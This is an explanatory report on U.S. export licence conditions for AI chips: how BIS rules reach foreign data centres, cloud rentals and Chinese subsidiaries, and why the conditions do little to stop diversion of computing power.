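# Export licence conditions on AI chips: how far they govern computing power abroad, and why they do not stop diversion

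## Background: chips, licences and rented computing power

Export licence conditions on AI chips are duties and limits that the United States government attaches to its permissions to ship advanced AI processors abroad. For example, a condition can forbid the buyer to resell the chips or require the buyer to screen the customers who rent time on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the U.S. Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods, issues the licences. BIS first restricted sales of these chips to China in October 2022. Since then it has widened its focus from where the chips go to who uses them, often in data centres that foreign companies own and operate.

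### What the chips do, and why numbers matter

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters. To run a model, a computer multiplies the parameters by numbers that represent the input, adds up the products, and repeats this through many layers. To train one, it does the same on enormous amounts of text or images and adjusts the parameters slightly after each pass. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do many of these multiplications at once. Analysts often measure computing power, or compute, in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips, made by the American company Nvidia, that would supply it.

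Large AI models need many chips. OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes five chips. Training takes far more because it involves so much arithmetic. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and the number in the Memphis cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI at about 100,000. It also cites estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030.

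The chips in a training run also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, which is why Nvidia sells the H100 with links that carry 900 gigabytes a second between chips. Ten thousand chips in one cluster are therefore more useful to a model developer than ten thousand spread over a hundred owners. For this reason, Harithas argues that China's total compute matters much less than whether it can gather enough in one place for at least one laboratory to keep up with American ones. He adds that Chinese developers have reportedly begun training across several data centres, which would loosen the constraint if it works well.

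### Owning and renting

A company that wants this much compute can buy the chips, but it must then house, power and cool them. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so ten thousand of them draw up to seven megawatts, not counting the rest of the building. Many companies rent instead. The customer opens an account with a cloud provider, reserves servers, and sends its data and programs over the network. The programs run on chips that stay in the data centre, and the customer downloads the result, which after a training run is the finished model.

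A customer in Shanghai can use chips in Malaysia without ever possessing them, which export lawyers call remote access. There can be several businesses between the chip and its user, since a data centre owner may lease whole servers to a cloud firm that rents them out by the hour.

Controls on shipping chips do little by themselves about remote access to computing power. BIS explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced its newest rule, that cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to reach advanced American computing from data centres outside the restricted countries. Outside estimates also leave out remote access. Harithas forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, but he did not examine Chinese use of foreign clouds through intermediaries.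 He also left smuggled chips out of the Chinese figure because nobody could count them well.

### Licences, conditions and lists

BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the U.S. rules that determine which exports need a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises it to keep a list of controlled items, prohibit unauthorised exports and require licences. The EAR cover shipments out of the United States, reexports (moving a controlled item from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changing the item's end use or end user within one foreign country).

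A licence requirement bars a transaction unless BIS permits it. The requirement can depend on the item and its destination, on the recipient, or on how the recipient will use the item (an end-use control). Under its stated review policy, BIS may presume that it will refuse an application, presume that it will approve it, or decide case by case. A licence condition is a duty or limit within a particular licence.

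BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews applications to ship Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, to China. Exporters already needed a licence and still do, but before the rule they could expect a refusal. BIS will now consider an application on its merits if the exporter certifies a list of terms. One of these is that the buyer will run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a provider's customer is and who owns or controls it. The licence requirement binds anyone who wants to ship the chip, but the terms matter only to exporters who apply.

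The EAR uses lettered country groups to determine which countries count as sensitive. The most important here is Country Group D:5, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes as the countries under a U.S. arms embargo. China is one of them, and for export purposes it includes Hong Kong. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. They also classify a company by where it and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as a Chinese customer.

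BIS also restricts organisations by name, placing these designated entities on the Entity List, the Military End-User List and similar registers. The Chinese organisations on the Entity List in 2022 included four that BIS had added in 2015 over supercomputers it believed served nuclear explosive activities, and five it had added in 2019 over very fast computing with ties to the military. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that an exporter who ships to a listed organisation without a licence breaks the rules even without knowing who the customer was. BIS wrote a rule to extend the controls to subsidiaries and other affiliates of certain listed organisations, but BIS (2025) then suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless it chose to extend the suspension.

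### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS needs a number that it can compare across designs. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-then-add steps (D = A × B + C) that the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed printed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip can usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this difference. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

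The H100 makes a good worked example, with one trap. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but the figure has an asterisk, and Nvidia's datasheet explains that it assumes "sparsity" and is half as high without it. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. BIS does not count the shortcut. The calculation for the main server version (SXM) is therefore:

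- at 16 bits, 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832;
- at 8 bits, 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

At 64 bits, the precision that scientific simulations often use, the same chip performs 67 trillion operations a second, for a score of 4,288. BIS uses the highest score, so the H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The slower version on a plug-in card scores about 12,100.

Both are far above the threshold BIS set in 2023, which controls chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. BIS also controlled chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they had enough performance per square millimetre of silicon, because a buyer could otherwise make up for weaker chips by using more of them. TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which often limits how fast it can run a model. In January 2026 BIS therefore limited the chips it might allow into China to those with a TPP below 21,000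 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

### The government's reasons

The official case for the controls is mainly military. In the rule that started them, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to make military planning, logistics and decisions faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. BIS also cited weapons design, including calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and objected to the use of AI to track and monitor Chinese citizens.

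BIS justified restricting the whole of China, rather than only its army and weapons laboratories, by pointing to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector. It argued that this policy makes it harder for outsiders to tell which goods will end up in a forbidden use, which weakens controls that depend on knowing the use. BIS made this argument about help for chip factories, but it applies at least as well to the chips themselves, because they look the same whatever they compute.

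The emphasis has since moved from the chips to the models. In 2023 BIS added that AI models trained on advanced chips could themselves improve the design and use of weapons. In May 2025, as Morgan Lewis recounts, it warned operators of foreign data centres with Chinese customers that training AI models on these chips could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction. The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers running models as well as training them, and its list of dangers includes cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms and disinformation. (Following an executive order, its text has "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence" or "AI".)

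In 2022 BIS described things it said China was already doing, whereas the 2026 passage is about what access to compute could make possible. The later claim is harder to confirm or refute, and it covers a much larger set of customers. Morrison Foerster reads the purpose more broadly still, as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for leading AI models, for civilian as well as military ends. Security arguments can also support looser rules. BIS justified relaxing its policy on the H200 in January 2026 by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

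### The rules since 2022

The main steps so far are these.

- 7 October 2022: BIS imposed the first controls on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, for China. It said that it would presume denial for most applications.
- 25 October 2023: BIS published a revised rule that defined the chips by TPP and extended the licence requirement to many more countries. The revision also covered companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau when they operate elsewhere.
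- 15 January 2025: in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with a licence requirement for the whole world and different treatment for different tiers of countries. Companies were to comply from 15 May.
- 13 May 2025: the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule. It objected to the burden on companies and to the offence given to dozens of countries in the second tier, but it left the text in the regulations for another year and a half.
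- 15 January 2026: BIS moved exports of H200-class chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions.
- 31 May 2026: BIS issued guidance to clear up the confusion that non-enforcement had left. As Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, exporters still needed a licence to supply companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever those companies were located.
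- 19 November 2026: a new BIS rule took effect that requires a licence for chips going to data centres, anywhere in the world, that supply large amounts of compute to such companies. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

Over four years, the controls have moved from chips entering China, to Chinese companies abroad, to computing power that Chinese companies rent. With each step, BIS has relied more on what foreign businesses do with hardware they already own. This raises the questions of whether the United States can govern that computing power through the conditions of an export licence, and what happens when a buyer never applies for one.

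## How U.S. law reaches a chip in a foreign company's data centre

The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can regulate what happens to AI chips in a Malaysian data centre that a Malaysian company owns and runs, because most of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to items. Once a chip falls under the rules, it generally stays under them as it crosses borders and changes hands, and each new holder has to follow them.

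BIS's *Subchapter C* defines items and activities "subject to the EAR" as those over which the agency has jurisdiction. A chip can be subject to the EAR without anyone needing a licence for it. Each sale or shipment therefore raises two separate questions, whether the rules cover the item and whether they require a licence for that transaction.

A few provisions apply to American citizens and companies, wherever they are, rather than to chips. These provisions limit work connected with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and certain military-intelligence uses. They can affect a cloud provider, but only for a narrow set of customers.

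### Origin, content and technology

The simplest case is a chip made in an American factory. BIS has jurisdiction over all U.S.-origin items wherever they are, so the chip remains subject to the EAR even after it has been resold several times in different countries.

The rules also cover some foreign products that contain American parts. Under the "de minimis" rule, a product is exempt if controlled U.S. content makes up only a small share of its value. Learn Export Compliance's *Subject to the EAR* gives the usual limits as 25 per cent for products shipped to most of the world and 10 per cent for those shipped to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. If a German company builds a $100,000 machine with $20,000 of controlled American parts, then under these limits U.S. law applies if the company ships it to Iran but not if it ships it to Malaysia. With $30,000 of such parts, the law applies in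 both cases. Some sensitive items have no minimum, and Morrison Foerster point out that exporters cannot use the de minimis rule to escape the November 2026 control on foreign data centres.

The content test works badly for AI servers. Their most valuable parts are the accelerators, and most of Nvidia's are made in Taiwan. On a plain reading, a processor made in Taiwan is not U.S.-origin content, even if an American company designed it, so a server full of such processors may have little U.S.-origin content.

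BIS reaches these servers through a foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or software. There are about a dozen such rules, including ones for Russia, Iran and supercomputers. The one for AI chips, section 734.9(h), applies only to items that meet both a product test and a destination test.

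To meet the product test, the item must be in certain entries of the control list. The main ones are 3A090, which covers the chips themselves, and 4A090, which covers computers that contain them. American technology must also have played a part in making it, in one of two ways:

- the item is itself the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR; or
- it comes from a factory outside the United States, and that factory, or a "major component" of it, is the direct product of listed American technology or software.

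BIS counts any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, as a major component. The equipment doesn't have to come from the United States, so a machine built in a third country with American technology can bring the advanced chips it helps make under U.S. law. Advanced chip factories depend heavily on such equipment, so few high-end accelerators fail the product test.

Under the 2024 version of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made chip was subject to the EAR only if the seller knew it was going to certain countries, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so ignoring warning signs is no defence. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) replaced the list of countries with "any location worldwide". *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export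 Control Framework* (2025), by the law firm Covington, describes the resulting rule as applying regardless of destination.

When BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including the worldwide licence requirement, it kept the part that gives it worldwide jurisdiction over the chips, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS can therefore later require licences for chips going to another country without first bringing those chips under the EAR.

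### One chip, from Taiwan to Malaysia

Suppose an American company designs a chip like the H100. A factory in Taiwan makes it, and a Taiwanese firm builds it into a server and sells the server to a Malaysian data centre operator with no foreign parent. Under the rules in force since 19 November 2026, the steps are as follows.

1. The factory makes the chip. The chip has never been in the United States, and it isn't of U.S. origin. It is subject to the EAR through section 734.9(h), because it is on the control list, the factory uses equipment based on American technology, and the chip is bound for a customer somewhere in the world. Nobody needs a licence at this point, since nothing has changed hands.

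2. The server builder in Taiwan receives the chip. U.S. law applies, and if the end user changes, this is an in-country transfer. Taiwan is not among the destinations that need a licence, so the sale can go ahead. If the server builder had a parent company in Beijing, the seller would need a licence.

3. The builder puts the chip into a server with parts from several other countries. This doesn't free the chip from the EAR. Section 734.9(h) expressly covers chips that will go into a computer, and a server containing them has its own entry on the control list.

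4. The builder ships the server to Malaysia. This is a reexport. U.S. law applies, and the builder now needs a licence, because Malaysia is one of five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 for their risk of diversion. (The others are Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.) An operator with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States would be exempt, provided the supplier reported the transaction.

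5. The Malaysian operator sells the server to another Malaysian company. This is an in-country transfer. The new requirement covers transactions within the five countries as well as shipments to them, so the operator needs a licence too, unless the buyer qualifies for the same exemption.

6. The operator keeps the server and rents it to a company in Shanghai. The chip stays where it is and so does the title to it.

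BIS can attach conditions at the fourth step, when the builder applies for its licence. Under the 2024 text, section 734.9(h) would not have covered the same shipment, because Malaysia was not on the list of countries and the buyer was not Chinese. For many years, BIS held that U.S. export law did not apply to the sixth step.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

BIS (2009) explained how the EAR applied to cloud and grid computing in an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the rules to the facts in one request. It wrote that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If the customer sent the results abroad, the provider would not normally count as the exporter, since the customer got the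 main benefit.

There were exceptions. A provider that sends its customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions is exporting them. An American provider also needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS warned that Treasury sanctions might separately require a licence to serve some customers.

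BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this reasoning to software that customers use on a server without downloading it. BIS found that the software was not exported, so there was no basis for requiring a licence, even when the user was a foreign government and the program was a restricted encryption product.

These letters put the Shanghai customer's rental outside the rules. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that U.S. export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the hardware would have needed a licence. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), Noah Tan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell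 chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, through a data centre in Indonesia. Tan describes such rentals as perfectly legal at the time.

BIS could still control a rental through the conditions on the chip's export. One of the five questions answered in the 2009 letter was about computers exported under a licence exception, a standing permission with terms attached. The terms barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the computers, in person or over a network. BIS answered that the bar still applied when the owner used such a computer to provide a service that was itself outside the EAR, and that the same was true of a computer exported under a licence with similar conditions. This answer, given thirteen years before the first controls on AI chips, is the legal foundation for controlling remote access through licence conditions.

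BIS then narrowed the bar considerably, deciding that it did not apply where individual access was impossible to distinguish. In a cloud that spreads work over many machines, it may be impossible to tell which machine a given user is on, and enforcing the bar would affect computers that had arrived without it. The exception probably matters less for training AI models, since the customer typically reserves a known set of servers for weeks. But it was an early sign that a condition on a chip is only useful if the operator can match chips to customers.

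People disagree about whether the gap was an oversight. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that remote access was "a feature of the last policy" (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). Nvidia has an obvious interest in that reading, but Tan also thinks the restraint was deliberate. He points out that the Biden administration could have attached access conditions to chip exports and chose not to issue specific requirements. He suggests that leaving the cloud open gave Washington a view of Chinese companies' activities and a threat it could use later. The 2009 letter is good evidence that BIS knew rentals were outside the rules, but it doesn't settle the matter, because BIS wrote it long before rented computers could train anything like a modern AI model.

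The letters still matter because, in Wiley's reading, the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres narrows BIS's old position considerably without overturning it. On that reading, the rule requires a licence for the chips but not for the rental itself.

### The headquarters test

Since November 2023 the licence requirement has also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, no matter how many layers of ownership separate them from the parent. If a Beijing company owns a Singapore company that owns a Malaysian one, a supplier to the Malaysian company needs a licence, and the supplier has to trace the ownership to find that out.

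BIS had to restate this on 31 May 2026 because of how it had edited its own rules. According to *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS moved the licence requirement for some of these items to a different section of the EAR in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system. When it suspended enforcement of that rule in May 2025, it did not restore the earlier text. Exporters could then reasonably wonder whether the older requirement for Chinese subsidiaries still applied, since it was now part of a system that BIS had said it would not enforce. In its 2026 restatement, BIS said that the pause covered only the newer requirements based on destination.

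It is unclear how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries in the meantime. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which one unnamed supply-chain source put the number in the hundreds of thousands, but there is no published method for that estimate. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter. If so, the confusion would have mattered mainly for other suppliers, such as server makers and distributors.

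In the guidance, BIS told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using, storing and servicing chips they already had until further notice, if they otherwise followed the rules. It also pointed companies to the procedure for disclosing their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig takes as a possible sign of stricter enforcement to come. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, objected that the guidance left another gap open because, in his view, chip factories such as Taiwan's TSMC no longer had to check with special care that their customers were not fronts for Chinese companies. In November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS narrowed the ways these factories can show that an advanced chip is not controlled.

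The headquarters test clearly applies to a Chinese company that buys chips, but it is less clear whether it ever applied to one that rents them. Section 734.9(h) lists the "end-user" among the parties whose headquarters count, and a company that leases every server in a building for five years looks much like an end user. The 2009 opinion, however, treats the customer as the buyer of a service, which suggests that it is not an end user. BIS described the November 2026 rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", so the existing controls probably did not already cover rentals. Yet in the same rule BIS makes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster call those claims significant but contestable.

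### Chips on American soil

Chips in Virginia are within U.S. jurisdiction, since BIS's scope rules cover every item in the country, but selling them there does not require a licence. BIS licenses exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the last of these can only happen within a foreign country. When Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company in Virginia, none of the three takes place, so there is no licence to which BIS could attach a condition. Tan notes that this is true even if the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company.

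Renting out the chips afterwards is not an export either, under the reasoning of the two advisory opinions. The 2014 letter dealt with this arrangement, in which a foreign user sends data to a server in the United States and gets results back. As a result, a supplier needs a licence to send one H100 to a Chinese company's Singapore office, but the company can rent ten thousand of them in Virginia without a licence. The limits on helping with weapons and military intelligence still apply to the American provider, though they depend on what it knows about the customer's work.

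The November 2026 rule leaves this route open. Rogelberg cites an estimate from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that data centres in the United States supply about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips. The share is probably so small, Tan suggests, because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home and U.S. surveillance law lets them obtain information about foreigners from American cloud providers. Some officials may prefer to keep the route open for the same reason.

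*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that experts convened by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also thought limiting access to data centres would be legally harder in the United States than overseas. They considered overseas limits "quite doable" because the government can attach them to the export itself.

### The Remote Access Security Act

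A bill in Congress would deal with both kinds of data centre. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, so that export controls could cover remote access to controlled technology. Tan describes the bill as treating remote access as an export. In the Malaysian example, BIS could then require a licence for the rental to the Shanghai company, even if the chip had arrived years earlier without conditions, and whether it was in Malaysia or Virginia.

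The bill would not ban anything until BIS wrote rules under the new power. Cloud providers would then have to check whether their customers were restricted or had a licence. BIS could seek civil and criminal penalties against U.S. and foreign companies that failed to comply.

Supporters of the bill argue that it makes little sense to restrict the sale of a chip while its computing power can still be rented. Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor in the House of Representatives, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. Tan adds that rentals in foreign and U.S. data centres should be closed off together, because a rule for foreign data centres alone would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States. He wrote this in May 2026, and in November BIS adopted a rule that covers only foreign data centres.

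Most of the difficulties concern scope. If the controls covered every foreign customer, American cloud companies would lose much ordinary business. Limiting them to Chinese customers would require providers to identify those using shell companies or disguised internet addresses. Rules that depended on what the customer was doing would also require providers to distinguish a large training run from uses such as video streaming. Tan suggests starting with organisations on the Entity List and their affiliates, and requiring an audit only when a customer rents more than a set amount of compute.

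The bill is better understood as granting a new power than as clarifying existing law. The House Select Committee on China says it clarifies that export control law already covers cloud computing, but that is hard to reconcile with what BIS has told companies since 2009.

The House passed a version of the bill in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version, which the Senate had not approved when Tan wrote in May 2026. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, when Rogelberg reported that renting from American data centres remained legal. If the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in the first days of January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

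### Is this extraterritorial?

In the last step of the Malaysian example, a Malaysian company rents out a machine from Taiwan, in a building in Malaysia, to a customer in China, and no American is involved. One objection is that if the U.S. government can require permission for this, it is regulating business between foreigners on foreign soil. Tan expects the countries that host these data centres to object to rules that extend American authority over infrastructure in their territory.

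U.S. law regulates the chip itself, so its legal status stays with it when a foreign operator acquires it, much as a neighbour's right of way across a garden binds whoever buys the house. No company has to buy these chips, and one that does accepts the terms on which they left the United States or a factory that relies on American technology.

This answer is persuasive when the operator saw and agreed to the licence conditions before delivery. It is weaker for a chip made entirely abroad, whose only American connection may be a machine in the factory, and for an operator whose obligations changed after it had paid. It would be weaker still under the Remote Access Security Act, because the government would be licensing a service instead of the movement of a physical good.

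A Malaysian court does not have to accept that U.S. law governs a chip in a Malaysian data centre. In practice, BIS relies on the operator's need for more chips. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres that go on serving large Chinese customers without a licence may "face future export restrictions", and BIS can also put foreign companies on the Entity List. These threats are serious for an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of hardware, but matter much less to one that already has all the chips it wants.

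## What a licence condition is and whom it binds

Some conditions on an export licence still apply long after the chips arrive. The main rules on licences and their conditions are in sections 750.7 and 750.8 of the EAR, in BIS's *Part 750*.

Under section 750.7, a licence covers only "the item(s), end-use(s), and parties described in the license application" and in any letters of explanation. For goods such as chips, the licence also limits the quantity and value. Applicants for AI chips must attach a purchase order, and BIS generally approves no more than the quantity ordered, according to the August 2026 text in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*. Records that a House committee released in November 2026 list approvals for specific buyers and quantities, including 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details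 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

### A licence without conditions is still narrow

BIS states in its *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014) that a licence doesn't permit a transaction merely because no condition forbids it. An exporter licensed to supply three end users can't supply a fourth unless the EAR allow that sale without a licence or under a licence exception. A licence for equipment also doesn't cover controlled technology for maintaining it.

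Until 2014, BIS often wrote such limits into licences as conditions, including "civil end use only" and bans on resale. It then dropped most of them as redundant and put a standard paragraph on every licence, limiting the licence to what the applicant described. A buyer that wants to resell its chips should therefore have the exporter ask for this in the application. If a licence names several end users, they can generally pass the chips among themselves. A merger or takeover involving a named company counts as a material change, and BIS expects a new application.

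It is less clear whether an operator may rent licensed chips to a customer whom the application never mentioned. A condition that BIS dropped in 2014 barred access by nationals of embargoed countries. BIS explained that such access was unauthorised anyway unless the applicant had asked for it, which suggests that at least some undisclosed customers fall outside the licence. But the reasoning in BIS's 2009 letter on cloud computing suggests that the operator would not need authorisation for a rental. The purpose stated in the application may settle some cases. An operator that promised to serve local hospitals and then leased the whole building to an AI developer has arguably changed the end use. BIS has good reason to write an express condition about customers, because it would avoid this argument.

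BIS also adds explanations or reminders, called "riders", to licences. Breaking a condition violates the EAR, but a rider imposes no requirement of its own. It does put the exporter on notice of what it describes, making it hard to plead ignorance later.

### What happens if the application was wrong

BIS relies on the applicant's statements when it grants a licence, and the applicant has to get some of the facts from the buyer. If the application or a supporting document contains a false statement or conceals a material fact, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it, so any shipments already made under it were unlicensed. Section 750.7 makes no exception for an exporter who believed what the buyer said.

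Under BIS's *Part 764*, which covers violations and penalties, a statement to BIS also continues in effect after it is made. The person who made it must notify BIS in writing immediately on learning of anything that suggests a material change in the facts or intentions. For example, an operator that told BIS it would serve only Malaysian companies must tell BIS if it now plans to serve others.

### How duties pass from the exporter to the cloud customer

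The exporter has the most duties, because it normally holds the licence. It is responsible for using the licence properly and for meeting every condition except those directed at someone else. It must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them and, if the licence requires it, get their written acknowledgement. When chips move between two foreign countries, the licence holder may be a foreign company, such as a Taiwanese server builder that ships to Malaysia.

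The foreign consignee is the company that receives the chips. BIS describes a condition as a requirement on the parties named on the licence, and its *Part 736* prohibits violating one. So a condition directed at a named consignee binds it under U.S. law, apparently even if it has signed nothing. Yet section 750.7 refers at one point to foreign consignees "who have agreed to such conditions", and a consignee that never saw the condition would have a reasonable complaint, which a signed acknowledgement removes.

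BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748* sets out a standard document in which the buyer describes how it will use the goods, undertakes to report changes, and promises not to resell or reexport the goods contrary to what it has said. The buyer also acknowledges that a false statement may lead to a fine, prison or the loss of access to American exports. *§ 748.11 Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), requires the person who signs to have authority to bind the company and control over the goods.

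This document is of limited use for AI chips. Outside China, which has its own end-user statement, BIS requires the document by default only for certain major military equipment, though it can ask for one in other cases. The promise not to resell also does little to limit rentals, because an operator can rent out a chip without selling it. For a data centre, the description of how the operator will use the chips matters most.

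The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the items. If a data centre operator buys its own chips, it is both consignee and end user. If one company buys them and another runs them, the licence can name both and give each its own conditions. For high-performance computers going to certain countries, BIS requires the end user to sign a security safeguard plan, a precedent for getting a direct commitment from whoever runs the machine.

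A cloud customer uses the chips but doesn't receive them, so it doesn't fit the definition. Normally its only obligations are those in its contract with the operator. BIS can require the operator to screen customers, as its January 2026 Federal Register rule did for H200 exports to China, and the operator can then write matching terms into its rental agreements. If the customer sublets the servers to a forbidden user, the operator can close the account or sue for breach of contract. The EAR also prohibit outsiders from knowingly helping to violate a licence, but a customer that doesn't know about the condition is bound only by its contract.

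This arrangement is weak because it depends on every business between the operator and the final user including the restriction in its contracts. If a cloud firm leases servers from the operator and leaves the restriction out of its own terms, its customers have no duty to observe it and may not know it exists.

The original licence doesn't name a company that buys the chips second-hand, but that company possesses chips that are still subject to the EAR. Morrison Foerster read the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres as covering later changes of use, even if the company that has the chips took no part in the original sale. On that reading, the rule can apply to an owner whom no licence condition ever bound.

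### What BIS can do about a breach

Under section 750.8, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence, in whole or in part, without notice. It can stop a shipment at any stage and, if the goods are already on their way, order their return or unloading. This gives BIS strong control over chips that have not yet reached the operator, but the section has no procedure for retrieving chips already in use, and revoking a licence does not disable them.

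The EAR also provide for civil fines for each violation, up to a maximum set by the Export Control Reform Act. For a wilful violation, a court can impose a criminal fine of up to $1 million and sentence an individual to up to 20 years in prison. These penalties are hard to impose on a foreign company with no assets or staff in the United States. A more practical penalty is a denial order, with which BIS can cut a company off from items subject to the EAR and cancel outstanding licences in which it has an interest.

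BIS can also refuse later applications. It considers the reliability of each party to a transaction, so an operator's breach can count against any exporter that applies to supply that operator.

The breach also limits what others can do with the chips, because BIS prohibits anyone from buying, selling, financing, using or servicing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If a manufacturer learns that an operator has broken its licence, it can't simply go on repairing the servers involved, even if it did nothing wrong when it sold them.

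### How long a condition lasts

Most licences are valid for four years, but that appears to be the time allowed for shipping, since BIS will consider an extension when, for instance, an emergency prevents shipment in that time. Section 750.7 sets no separate expiry date for conditions. On the natural reading, a condition on how the operator uses the chips therefore lasts as long as the operator has them, unless the licence sets an end date.

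The exception is a change in the export rules. If a chip later becomes exportable without a licence, the exporter and the foreign consignee are no longer bound by conditions that applied only because of the licence. If it becomes eligible for a licence exception instead, the terms of the exception replace those conditions. For example, if BIS stopped requiring licences for Malaysia, Malaysian operators could be free of the screening duties attached to chips they had bought years earlier, though BIS could still punish past breaches. So BIS can't relax its policy on new sales without also loosening the conditions on chips already sold, unless it puts the same duties into the regulations.

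BIS can change conditions in the other direction too. In 2015 the United States took Cuba off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, which also removed Cuba from a country group that many existing licence conditions referred to. BIS issued a general order that rewrote all of those conditions so that they still covered Cuba. The order preserved an old restriction, but BIS's power to revise licences isn't limited to such cases, so an operator that accepts a condition can't be sure that its wording will stay the same.

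### Why future supply matters more than fines

BIS gets most of its influence from the operator's need for newer chips, spare parts and technical support, so that influence depends on the operator's plans. Suppose that serving a forbidden customer would bring the operator an extra profit *G*, that its future access to American chips and support is worth *V*, and that BIS will discover the breach with probability *p*. Leaving fines aside, the breach pays only if *G* is greater than *p* × *V*. If *G* is $10 million and *V* is $200 million, the breach is not worth the risk when the chance of discovery is above 5 per cent. For a company that bought once and plans to buy nothing more, *V* is close to zero and the breach pays at almost any value of *p*.

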